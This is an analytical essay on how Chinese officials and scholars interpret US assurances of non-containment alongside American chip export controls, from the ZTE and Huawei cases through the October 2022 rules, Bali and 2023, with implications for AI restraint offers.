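# How Chinese strategists interpret US assurances on technology competition and AI

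## Background: what an assurance is, how US technology controls work, and who speaks for China

American presidents and officials have told Beijing many times that the United States does not seek to contain China. Since 2018 Washington has also imposed successive restrictions on the chips and chipmaking machines that Chinese firms may obtain. Chinese officials and scholars have had to weigh the assurances against these restrictions. Their judgement now also bears on whether Beijing would believe an American offer to jointly slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

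One week in November 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty of interpreting US assurances. On 16 November the US Commerce Department filed a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from renting large amounts of computing power on advanced chips in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same day, President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug at the airport and quotes Trump predicting that, with the two of them in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

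John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule and called China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A Chinese analyst trying to work out what Washington intended had to decide how much weight to give the rule, the congressman and the president.

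### Assurance, restraint and containment

An assurance is a statement or act meant to convince a rival that it will not be harmed if it shows restraint. A restraint offer is a more specific proposal in which a state, or firms that it could bind, offers to limit its own AI development or use, usually if others do the same. In its assurances, the United States most often denies pursuing containment. In Chinese usage, containment (遏制, *ezhi*) means a policy of holding back China's development itself, not only its military power.

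Much of the quarrel depends on how broad that definition is, so an American official who denies containment and a Chinese official who alleges it can both be sincere. American officials defend their controls as protection against particular dangers. When it announced the November rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said that it wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commerce and objected only to uses that threaten national security. By that account, a control on AI chips is not containment, but it may well be under the Chinese definition, since the same chips run civilian AI. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for both military and civilian purposes. Some American writers also use the disputed word. *How US Export Controls Have (and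 Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that credits the controls with a good deal, refers to a US "strategy for containing China".

Even with an agreed definition, Beijing would struggle to tell whether an American assurance was sincere. Suppose the American government could be one of two types. A benign one would leave China's development alone if China showed restraint, while a hostile one would try to slow China down whatever it did. Both would like China to lower its guard, so both have reason to promise that they intend no harm. If both are equally likely to make that promise, Beijing cannot use it to tell which type it faces.

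Beijing could learn something from a costly signal, which is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose or risk too much by imitating. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) models when such signals can succeed. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The act must be dangerous enough to deter a bluffer but safe enough for an honest state to attempt. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain that scholars disagree about whether such acts exist. Offensive realists in international relations hold that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, while their critics think that rational, benign states should always be able to find a signal that meets both conditions.

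How much a government gives up through an act also depends on its motive, which outsiders cannot see. Even a hostile government could have reason to sell China good AI chips, though such sales look like a concession. An Asia Society essay that opposes the sales reports that American supporters want to keep Chinese developers dependent on the software of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, so that they do not build a Chinese alternative. A government with that aim would give up little by allowing the sales, so a Chinese reader who knows the argument has grounds to discount them as a sign of goodwill.

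Public statements are useful even when they prove nothing about intentions. Once two leaders have announced an understanding, either side can judge the other's later conduct by it, as the commerce ministry did in November.

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell or transfer certain goods, software or technology abroad. Whether a transaction needs a licence can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications, and for some goods it announces in advance that it will normally refuse a licence.

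The rules define controlled chips largely by performance. The controls of October 2022 set a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia then made versions of its best products for China that stayed below it. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the government added those chips to the controlled list in 2023. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the line, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet the revised limits. Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* reports that in April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 too, with a presumption of denial. American officials can describe these changes as closing successive loopholes in pursuit of one purpose.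 For the buyer, they mean that a product that is legal today may be unavailable next year, and that a published threshold doesn't guarantee future access to the chips below it.

Controls on the recipient work mainly through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations. Suppliers need a licence to export covered goods to a listed organisation, and the department often refuses it. Listing does not formally ban trade, but a supplier may drop the customer rather than apply. Triolo, a consultant who is critical of the controls, counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added since 2022, some of them far up the supply chain. Because a listed company could trade through a subsidiary, Washington extended listing in September 2025 to firms at least half owned by listed ones, but later suspended the extension.

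Controls on use still apply after the goods are sold. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, for example, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will be used in a data centre that rents out computing power on a large scale to companies based in China, wherever that data centre is.

American export controls also apply to some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can need an American licence if certain US technology or software was used to produce it, or if the plant that made it relies on such technology. A chip made in Taiwan with American machines can fall under the rule even if a Chinese company designed it and no American firm takes part in the sale. A separate test covers foreign products that contain American parts. It normally exempts products with a small share of controlled American content, but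 Morrison Foerster notes that the remote-access rule allows no such exemption. Beijing calls this reach "long-arm jurisdiction", and the foreign ministry used the term again in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Chips attract this attention because AI systems have tended to become more capable as developers train them with more computation. AI Frontiers explains that American officials had been following evidence for this tendency, known as "scaling laws". If this tendency holds, whoever lacks the best chips falls behind. Chipmaking tools matter one stage earlier, in producing the chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and each machine costs more than $100 million. China would probably have received its first in 2019 without American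 pressure on the Dutch government.

The results up to mid-2025 were uneven. The same commentary cites an American estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce only 200,000 AI chips that year, while China legally imported about a million reduced-performance Nvidia chips in 2024. Chinese AI models nevertheless scored close to American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that controls alone can succeed, but describes their aim as slowing Chinese AI progress and giving the United States more time. That aim matters more to Chinese strategists assessing American intentions than the doubt about success, because a policy that fails to hold China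 back may still have been an attempt to do so.

### Who speaks for China

The Chinese state publishes a great deal. Analysts of Chinese politics rank these texts by the position of whoever issues them, while foreign reporters often quote whatever appears first. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013) sets out the ranking for leaders, official protests and the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

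| Authority | Leaders | Official protests | People's Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president, premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| High | Politburo member, vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Middle | Central Committee department chief, minister | Foreign ministry spokesman's statement | Observer article |
| Lowest | Provincial party chief, governor | Answer at a foreign ministry briefing | Quasi-authoritative commentary |

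They drew the ladder from military crises, in which a move up it was a meaningful signal. Before China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, its protests rose over seven months from regional officials to the foreign ministry and finally to a statement by the government itself. Nobody has shown that the ladder also predicts Chinese behaviour in technology disputes, though the order of authority should be much the same.

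A leader's words in Chinese state media are the most authoritative source, because officials have vetted both the text and any translation. Leaders are expected to express a common position on foreign policy, so their statements normally show what the leadership has agreed to say, but not who argued against it or what Xi thinks in private. A readout, a government's published account of a meeting, is also selective. Ng reports that Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen dealt with Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. The Chinese readout, in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits both. It also omits chips and export controls, although two Chinese ministries had denounced the new rule two days earlier. Leaving out chips and export controls is good evidence of what Beijing wanted the summit to be about, but weak evidence that it had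 dropped its objections to the rule.

The foreign and commerce ministries put the state's objections on record, and their comments reliably show which American acts Beijing contests and on what grounds. They are weaker evidence of how deeply the leadership cares, since an answer at a briefing may only register a position. Godwin and Miller do not rank the commerce ministry, which handles Chinese policy on export controls, but a reply from its spokesperson to reporters presumably carries about as much authority as one from the foreign ministry. Both ministries answered the remote-access rule through spokespeople, whose replies rank well below a formal government statement.

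The authority of a commentary in the party press depends on who signs it. Editorials and "commentator" articles in the People's Daily represent the views of the newspaper as an institution, and through it those of the Central Committee. Articles signed by individuals do not, and neither does most comment from the state news agency Xinhua. Articles signed "Zhong Sheng" fall somewhere between these two groups. The byline sounds like "voice of China" in Chinese and seems to belong to the newspaper's international staff, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, at first called these articles quasi-authoritative and later put them, at best, at the top of the non-authoritative class. They show which arguments the party press wants to circulate. Some of those arguments are aimed at foreign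 readers. The Lowy Institute found Zhong Sheng commentaries from 2025 that quoted American experts against US tariffs, apparently to sway opinion in the United States.

Foreigners quote Global Times, a mass-market paper under the People's Daily, more readily than any other Chinese source, but it deserves less weight than it gets. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, holds that nothing in it is authoritative, because it is a commercial venture that does not represent its parent. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2021), RAND judged threats against Australia by Hu Xijin, then the paper's editor, extremely unlikely to be a government signal. Other official outlets had not repeated them. Still, Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that early pieces in such outlets indicate the nationalist pressure the government is allowing to build and the limits of permitted debate.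 A commerce ministry statement also keeps the ministry's authority when Global Times prints it.

It is harder to tell how far research institutes tied to the state speak for the government. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which matters for technology policy, is linked by outside analysts to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Its researchers may know what officials worry about, and Godwin and Miller count think tanks among the bodies that try to influence foreign policy. An article under a researcher's name can therefore be evidence that an argument is being put to the leadership, but not that anyone there accepted it.

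University scholars have less access and usually more room to disagree, so they are the best public source on the reasoning behind Chinese distrust but a weak source on decisions. Swaine (2021), in *Recent Chinese Views on the Taiwan Issue*, found that official texts still put peaceful unification first, while a growing number of non-authoritative writers thought it would come only under coercion. These writers may have been saying what officials could not, or speaking for themselves. Swaine warns that open sources of any rank are not conclusive evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

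### Bargaining and translation

Every Chinese text, whatever its rank, is hard to interpret for two reasons. The first is that governments publish to get something. A ministry that calls an American assurance empty may believe it, or may want more in return for cooperating. Praise for the relationship just before a summit is equally hard to interpret. In its reply of 17 November, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and also expressed hope for consultation, as a negotiator might be expected to do whether or not Beijing had given up on American promises.

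Scholars disagree about how much such threats reveal. Some experiments suggest that Chinese audiences approve of tough, vague language even when no action follows, which would let leaders bluster without acting. Wong (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the use of force* by counting 19 phrases that imply unspecified consequences in 1,111 People's Daily articles about Taiwan from 2016 to 2022. When these phrases' share of the words rose by one percentage point, the odds of a military escalation the next day rose 2.7-fold. This is evidence that official language can help predict action. However, the study covers only force against Taiwan, where Beijing's stakes are highest, and it doesn't test whether those making the threats think the Americans are insincere.

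Translation is the other difficulty, because a reader who compares only English versions could find a change of tone where the Chinese wording has stayed the same. The Chinese text of the commerce ministry's reply, as copied by the financial newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), warns of countermeasures if the American side 一意孤行 (*yi yi gu xing*), an idiom for clinging to a course and refusing to listen to advice. Global Times translates it as "going its own way", which need not be a criticism in English. In a 2021 Zhong Sheng article, the same idiom follows a near-synonym, and Swaine translates the pair as "acting recklessly and arbitrarily". The ministry also accuses Washington of 泛化 (*fanhua*), stretching the concept of national security to cover too much. Global Times writes that Washington "generalized" the concept, which hardly sounds like an accusation, while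 Xinhua, reporting the foreign ministry's parallel complaint, uses "overstretched".

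## 2018 to 2022: from the Huawei listing to the Bali promises and the October chip controls

### ZTE and Huawei

Before Joe Biden became president in January 2021, Chinese officials saw American export controls bring one large Chinese technology company close to bankruptcy and badly damage another. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, which makes telecommunications equipment, for seven years. ZTE had pleaded guilty the year before to illegally shipping American goods to Iran, and the department found that it had since lied about disciplining the staff responsible. The company could not build its products without American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened on its behalf. ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, replace its board and accept American compliance monitors, and the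 department lifted the ban in July.

Huawei got no comparable reprieve. The department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, citing national security and alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran. A week later Trump called the company very dangerous and said in the same remarks a trade deal might include it. In 2020 the department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped producing Huawei's most advanced processors.

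Xi Jinping told an assembly of scientists in May 2018 that China could not obtain core technologies by asking for them, buying them or begging for them. That spring and summer, Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, ran 35 articles on technologies for which China relied on foreigners. The phrase 卡脖子 (*ka bozi*), meaning to have someone by the throat, became the usual name for the problem.

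This conclusion was about dependence more than American motives. A company that cannot work without foreign parts is vulnerable even while the foreign government is friendly, because a later government may not be. An assurance concerns only Washington's intentions, so it can't remove that vulnerability. China therefore had reason to build its own chips whether or not it believed American leaders.

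### Anchorage and Tianjin

Biden's senior officials first met their Chinese counterparts in Anchorage, Alaska, on 18 March 2021. Nikkei Asia's *How it happened* (2021) reproduces the State Department transcript of the opening remarks. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the relationship would be competitive, collaborative or adversarial as each issue required. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, added, "We do not seek conflict, but we welcome stiff competition."

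Yang Jiechi, the Communist Party's most senior foreign policy official, replied that any competition should focus on economics. He accused Washington of long-arm jurisdiction and of overstretching national security, complaints that Chinese ministries would repeat about the remote-access rule in 2026. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, objected that the United States had announced new sanctions over Hong Kong on 17 March, just before the Chinese delegation left home. He asked whether Washington hoped to gain an advantage in the talks.

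Chinese officials turned their complaints into demands in Tianjin on 26 July 2021, when vice foreign minister Xie Feng gave Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, two lists. He described one as "US wrongdoings that must stop" (China Daily, 2021); the other covered individual cases that concerned China. The listed wrongdoings included the suppression of Chinese companies and the request that Canada extradite Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief. Meng went home that September after an agreement with American prosecutors, but the controls on Huawei stayed in place.

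Wang Yi met Sherman separately and set three "bottom lines". Washington must not try to subvert China's political system or infringe its sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also "must not attempt to obstruct or even interrupt China's development process", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman* (2021). Wang argued that modernisation is not an exclusive American right, and he urged Washington to remove all its unilateral sanctions, high tariffs, long-arm jurisdiction and "technology blockade" as soon as possible.

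No American government was likely to accept that demand, since "all" covers a sanctioned weapons laboratory as well as a phone maker. Wang may have been asking for more than he expected to get. The demand is still good evidence of how Beijing classifies technology controls. Wang put them under China's right to develop, alongside the survival of its political system and its territorial claims, rather than under trade, where the two sides could have bargained over them more easily.

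Wang Yi also gave an assurance that China's development was not meant to challenge or replace the United States. According to the same readout, Sherman said that Washington had no intention of restricting China's development or containing it. The State Department's account emphasised her concerns about Chinese actions that undermined the international order. Wang Wei of Fudan University, who quotes that account in *Sherman Visit a Trial Balloon for Future Actions*, thought that Sherman had generally agreed to Wang Yi's conditions. On technology, even the Chinese readout doesn't support this, because in it Sherman denies hostile intent but does not promise to lift any controls.

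### Why Beijing refused the word "competition"

The Biden administration saw "competition" as a kind of reassurance, because it meant a contest that stopped short of war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former officials for a history of Biden's China policy and concluded that their objective was "competitive coexistence". The officials thought neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic harm, so they wanted to keep American advantages while avoiding war. Their diplomats hoped to steady the relationship by persuading Beijing that "strategic competition" was the right way to describe it.

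Beijing rejected that description throughout these years, partly on the grounds that competition would not stay within limits. In February 2022 Wang Yi told Blinken that the long-term, fierce competition some American officials wanted was likely to turn into full-blown confrontation, according to CGTN's *Wang Yi urges U.S. to practice its promises* (2022). He called talk of such competition a signal of containment.

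Chinese officials and scholars also thought the word inaccurate, though they did not deny that the two countries compete. Yang had allowed for economic competition at Anchorage, and Wang said in the February call that the relationship contained both competition and cooperation. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argued that such a complex relationship naturally has a competitive side, but that a policy built only on rivalry misses chances to manage the rest. Blinken had summed up the administration's policy in May 2022 as "invest, align, compete", which tied spending at home to the need to beat China. In *Constructive Talks or Just Hot Air?*, Sun (2022) argued that this would leave Biden less room to adjust his China policy as domestic conditions and partisan fighting grew worse.

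China probably also rejected the word because accepting it would have weakened its complaint about the controls. Withholding a valuable input is normal between declared competitors, but it needs a justification between partners with some differences. Rejecting the word therefore preserved Beijing's grounds for treating each new restriction as a wrong.

### The "five noes"

Chinese officials preferred to judge American policy by statements they attributed to Biden. Chinese state media first quoted him making them at a video summit with Xi in November 2021, according to VOA's *Did Biden Make a Series of Promises to Xi?* The version VOA quotes from that meeting doesn't mention a new Cold War, which was the first item when Wang Yi recited the list two months later. The list then settled at five items, which Beijing calls the "five noes", or the "four noes and one no-intention" (四不一无意, *si bu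 yi wuyi*), since the last concerns what the United States does not intend to do.

American officials said some of these things in public, but not all together and not always in the same words. The table compares the Chinese list with remarks recorded by VOA and in the Anchorage transcript, and with two accounts of the leaders' November 2022 meeting in Bali. Those accounts are Kim and Miller's *Biden tells Xi there doesn’t have to be a ‘new Cold War’* (2022) and the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022).

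| Promise in the Chinese list | Nearest American public wording |
|---|---|
| The United States does not seek a new Cold War | Biden, November 2022: there does not have to be one |
| It does not aim to change China's system | Blinken, May 2022: "We do not seek to transform China's political system" |
| It is not revitalising its alliances against China | White House, November 2022: it will compete with China partly by aligning efforts with allies and partners |
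| It does not support Taiwan independence | Blinken, June 2023: the Biden administration does not support it |
| It has no intention to seek conflict with China | Sullivan, March 2021: "We do not seek conflict" |

Most of the list therefore resembles stated American policy. But the two governments differ widely on alliances, because the White House presented its allies as a means of competing with China. None of the five promises mentions technology, trade or economic development, so Washington could have kept all five and still restricted chips.

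About ten weeks after the video summit, China began to complain that Washington was not acting on its promises. On 27 January 2022 Wang told Blinken that American policy had not changed in substance and that Biden's position "has not been fully implemented", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Speaks with U.S. Secretary of State Antony Blinken* (2022). His urgent demands concerned the Beijing Winter Olympics, Taiwan and what he called anti-China "small cliques", not chips. According to the same readout, Blinken replied that Biden's stated position had not changed. The State Department's summary of the call ran to 80 words and dealt mainly with the danger of Russian action in Ukraine (The Japan Times, 2022).

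The contrast was greater after Yang met Sullivan in Luxembourg on 13 June. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Yang lists all five promises and says that China attaches great importance to them. He accuses Washington of "all-round containment and repression", refuses to define the relationship by competition, and then repeats the list as a demand for "concrete actions". In its few lines on the meeting, the White House (2022) mentioned no promises and said that Sullivan stressed open lines of communication "to manage competition". An American official told The Washington Times (2022) that Sullivan had pressed for the release of detained Americans and asked for help with North Korea.

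Words missing from an American readout may still have been spoken, but Washington was reluctant to endorse the Chinese list. Xinhua reported that Blinken had reaffirmed the promises in Beijing in June 2023. When VOA asked the State Department to confirm this, it pointed to his public remarks, which mentioned no promises to Xi. Wei Jingsheng, an exiled Chinese dissident, told VOA that a promise, unlike a statement, implies an obligation between two parties. A president can later change a stated policy, but if Beijing has called that policy a promise, it could treat the change as a breach.

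In September 2022 Wang Yi suggested that Biden's officials, not the president, were at fault. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi* (2022), an account of his answers at the Asia Society in New York, he said that the administration's "team" had not turned the five noes into policy and that the list of American sanctions kept growing. In his speech there he compared the Americans to an orchestra playing from two scores. Wang may have believed that Biden and his team were at odds. The argument was also convenient, because it let Beijing object to the policy without calling the president a liar, and still hold him to his words later.

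### The controls of 7 October 2022

Six days before Wang spoke in New York, Sullivan (2022) had described a new aim for export controls. Under the old "sliding scale", the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

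To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and doubles performance. If China can always buy chips two generations old, its imports will have a quarter of the best chip's performance. If Washington instead fixes the limit at today's best chip, the gap will keep widening even if nobody tightens the rule. China's imports will have an eighth of the best chip's performance after six years and a thirty-second after ten.

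Sullivan also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be a "strategic asset" as well as a preventive tool, because they could penalize adversaries and, over time, weaken them on the battlefield.

The Commerce Department published its new rule three weeks later. It had already warned the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in late August that they would need licences for some shipments to China, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini recounts. The full text, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), dealt first with the chips themselves. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions together:

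1. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
2. It scored at least 4,800 for processing, where the score is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of each operation.

A chip performing 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits reaches the processing threshold, and so does one performing 300 trillion at 16 bits. Nvidia's A100, which many companies then used to train AI, had a processing score of 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. The transfer rate matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

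Officials would normally refuse a licence, whoever the Chinese buyer was. The department restricted supplies for any supercomputer in China above a certain power and density, and it applied the controls to chips made in other countries with American technology. It tightened the foreign-product rules further for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres and military-linked universities as well as the commercial AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. In some cases, a Chinese company needed an American licence to send its own chip design abroad for manufacture if it had used American software to produce the design. The department justified this by saying that chips designed by Chinese firms had previously ended up in military programmes.

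If the rule had stopped there, China could have answered by making the chips at home. The next part dealt with chipmaking tools. It added certain advanced machines to the list of controlled goods and went on to restrict the factories that might use them. A supplier needed a licence to send anything subject to American export rules, however ordinary, to a plant in China that it knew was making chips beyond set limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the limits:

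- logic chips, which carry out calculations, with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Officials would presume against a licence if the plant had Chinese owners, and would decide case by case if it belonged to a multinational.

Finally, the rule required a "US person", which includes American citizens and companies, to get a licence before helping to develop or produce such chips in China, even when the goods involved had no American content. An American engineer who serviced a foreign-made machine at a covered plant without a licence could break the law. Earlier limits on US persons had generally applied only to those who knew their work would support a weapons programme or a military intelligence service. The bureau argued that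 China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which links civilian industry with the armed forces, made such knowledge too hard to obtain. The tool controls took effect at once, the limits on US persons on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

The bureau justified these measures by citing Chinese military modernisation, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also softened some effects. For example, a temporary licence, valid until April 2023, let many foreign companies keep assembling and testing covered chips in China for customers elsewhere. Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) nevertheless concluded that the changes together created an "effective embargo" on what China needed to make certain advanced chips and supercomputers.

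### Bali

Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November, five weeks after the rule. According to the White House readout, Biden told Xi that the United States would "compete vigorously", partly by investing at home and working with allies. He added that both countries must manage the competition responsibly so that it did not veer into conflict. The readout does not mention chips or export controls.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022) is several times as long as the White House readout. It reports that Biden repeated the five noes and also denied any wish to contain China, "halt China's economic development" or decouple the two economies. These added denials matter more for technology than the five noes because they concern development. They do not appear in the White House readout.

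Xi said he took the five noes "very seriously". Without naming the October rule, he said that starting a technology war, building barriers and cutting supply chains served nobody's interests. He warned that containment would only strengthen the will of the Chinese people. He said he could accept competition in which countries learn from each other and improve together. In a passage on the two political systems, he told the Americans to stop "talking in one way and acting in another".

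Five weeks after the United States imposed its most severe technology controls yet, China's leadership said publicly that it valued Biden's statements, and complained about technology in general terms. This is weak evidence that Xi believed Biden. Xi had just secured a third term as party leader and may simply have wanted calmer relations. The published promises also gave Beijing a text to cite, which it did a year later, when the Chinese Foreign Ministry reported that Biden had reaffirmed in San Francisco "the five commitments he made in Bali".

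### Whether the promises and the controls were consistent

American officials could argue that Biden had never promised to stop competing over technology. In their account of Bali, he told Xi in the same conversation that the United States would compete hard and that it wanted to avoid conflict. Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively so that it did not turn into conflict. If the United States avoids war, leaves China's political system alone and does not support independence for Taiwan, it has kept its word on those points, whatever it does about semiconductors.

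They could also defend the rule as a security measure no broader than necessary. The computers that train commercial AI can also model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. If an exporter cannot tell which Chinese customer will pass a chip to the armed forces, a ban on sales to the armed forces alone will fail. The bureau estimated that the whole rule would add only about 1,700 licence applications a year, and it left most trade with China untouched. On this view, which officials would call "small yard, high fence", a government can deny a rival some inputs to military power without opposing its prosperity.

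The Carnegie history supports the claim that officials saw their policy this way, but it relies heavily on their own recollections and acknowledges that these may include some "self-aggrandizements". It also finds that the diplomacy foundered in Biden's first two years. He often described the relationship as a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism, which made it harder to reassure Beijing about American intentions.

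The Chinese case starts from the US promise not to contain China or halt its development. Most advanced chips do not go into weapons. The bureau wrote that chipmaking equipment serves communications, health care and transport, yet it applied the chip controls to every buyer in China, including hospitals and car makers. In its press release, an official cited China's wish to become a world leader in AI by 2030 among the reasons for acting. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the United States was acting partly against the ambition itself. By the bottom line Wang had set in Tianjin, a rule that kept China from buying or making the best chips obstructed its development.

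Sullivan's speech makes this case much stronger. He said that preserving America's technological edge was both a domestic issue and a national security issue, so military danger cannot have been the only reason for wanting a lead. He also wanted the lead to be as large as possible, an aim with no stopping point. An assurance is useful to a rival if restraint earns it something, but China could not earn relief from this policy, because it would remain a competitor even if it cut its armed forces in half.

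Whether the October rule was consistent with the Bali promises depends largely on whose record of the promises is right. The rule broke none of the five noes, but it is much harder to reconcile with the denial of containment that the Chinese ministry attributes to Biden in Bali, at least in the Chinese sense of the word. Biden may well have said it, since the ministry had attributed a similar denial to Sherman a year earlier, but both reports come from the same interested source. Washington can more easily argue that it kept the promise not to "halt" economic development, since slowing one industry does not halt an economy.

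Beijing raised the question again after Bali. On 23 December, Wang Yi told Blinken by telephone to stop "containing China while calling for dialogue" (Xin, 2022, *Wang Yi urges US to stop ‘containing China while calling for dialogue’*).

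## 2023: Chinese answers to "de-risking" and "small yard, high fence"

### Xi names the United States

On 6 March 2023, Xi Jinping told delegates to China's main political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China". The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2023), citing Xinhua, reported that he blamed this policy for unprecedented and severe challenges to the country's development.

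Yang Jiechi had already accused Washington of all-round containment when he met Sullivan in June 2022. This time Xi, the party's general secretary, made the charge in public and named the United States. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, called this unusual because Xi had generally refrained from criticising the United States directly. In Bali he had complained about a technology war without saying who had started it. The next day Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said that if Washington kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing", according to the Rockbridge Report (2023), an American university news site. "Guardrails" was the Biden administration's word for the talks and hotlines that it hoped would keep competition from turning into war.

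McDonald (2023), in *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'*, wrote that Chinese leaders do think the United States is out to sabotage their country. Xi's speech alone cannot establish that, because he was addressing a domestic audience after a year of weak growth, and foreign hostility was a convenient explanation for the weak growth. The speech is better evidence of the line he wanted Chinese officials to take.

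### What Yellen and Sullivan promised

Two American officials answered the charge in April, beginning with Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen at Johns Hopkins University on 20 April. In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, she denied that American security measures were designed to win an economic advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". She said the American strategy was investing at home, "not suppressing or containing any other economy", and that a full separation of the two economies would be disastrous for both. Her denial is in an American text and covers technology, whereas the denial of containment that Beijing attributed to Biden in Bali appears only in the Chinese record.

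Yellen gave up none of the instruments, however. She listed export controls, the Entity List, sanctions and the screening of Chinese investment, and added that Washington was considering limits on American investment in China. She said it would not compromise on security even if that hurt the US economy. Her principles for such measures were that they would be narrow, aimed at clear objectives and easy to understand, but also "readily adaptable when circumstances change". A Chinese company planning its purchases would have found the last principle hard to reconcile with the others.

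A week later, Sullivan (2023) gave *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* at the Brookings Institution in Washington. He described the controls as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. He denied that they were a "technology blockade", a term Wang Yi had used in Tianjin, and pointed out that trade with China had set a record in 2022. He also adopted a phrase from European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who had said that Europe was for "de-risking" and not decoupling.

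De-risking and the small yard are separate policies, though Sullivan described them within a few sentences of each other and Chinese critics often treated them as one. De-risking concerns American imports. Sullivan's example was critical minerals, and he said one country processes more than 80 percent of them. The small yard limits what China can buy, and refusing to sell it chips does nothing to reduce American dependence on Chinese minerals.

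Sullivan limited the yard to "technology that could tilt the military balance". Yellen's limit was wider because she also reserved the right to act over human rights, including surveillance. Sullivan's test works well for a part used only in missiles, but it excludes very little in AI, where civilian and military users want the same chips and almost any advance "could" affect the balance. Neither speaker withdrew the aim Sullivan had announced in September 2022, to keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies.

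### The Chinese rebuttals

The state-run China Daily reported the assurance. In *Yellen opposes China 'decoupling'*, Heng (2023) wrote that Yellen had opposed decoupling while keeping an aggressive approach on various issues. Over the following months, Chinese critics made three arguments against the American position.

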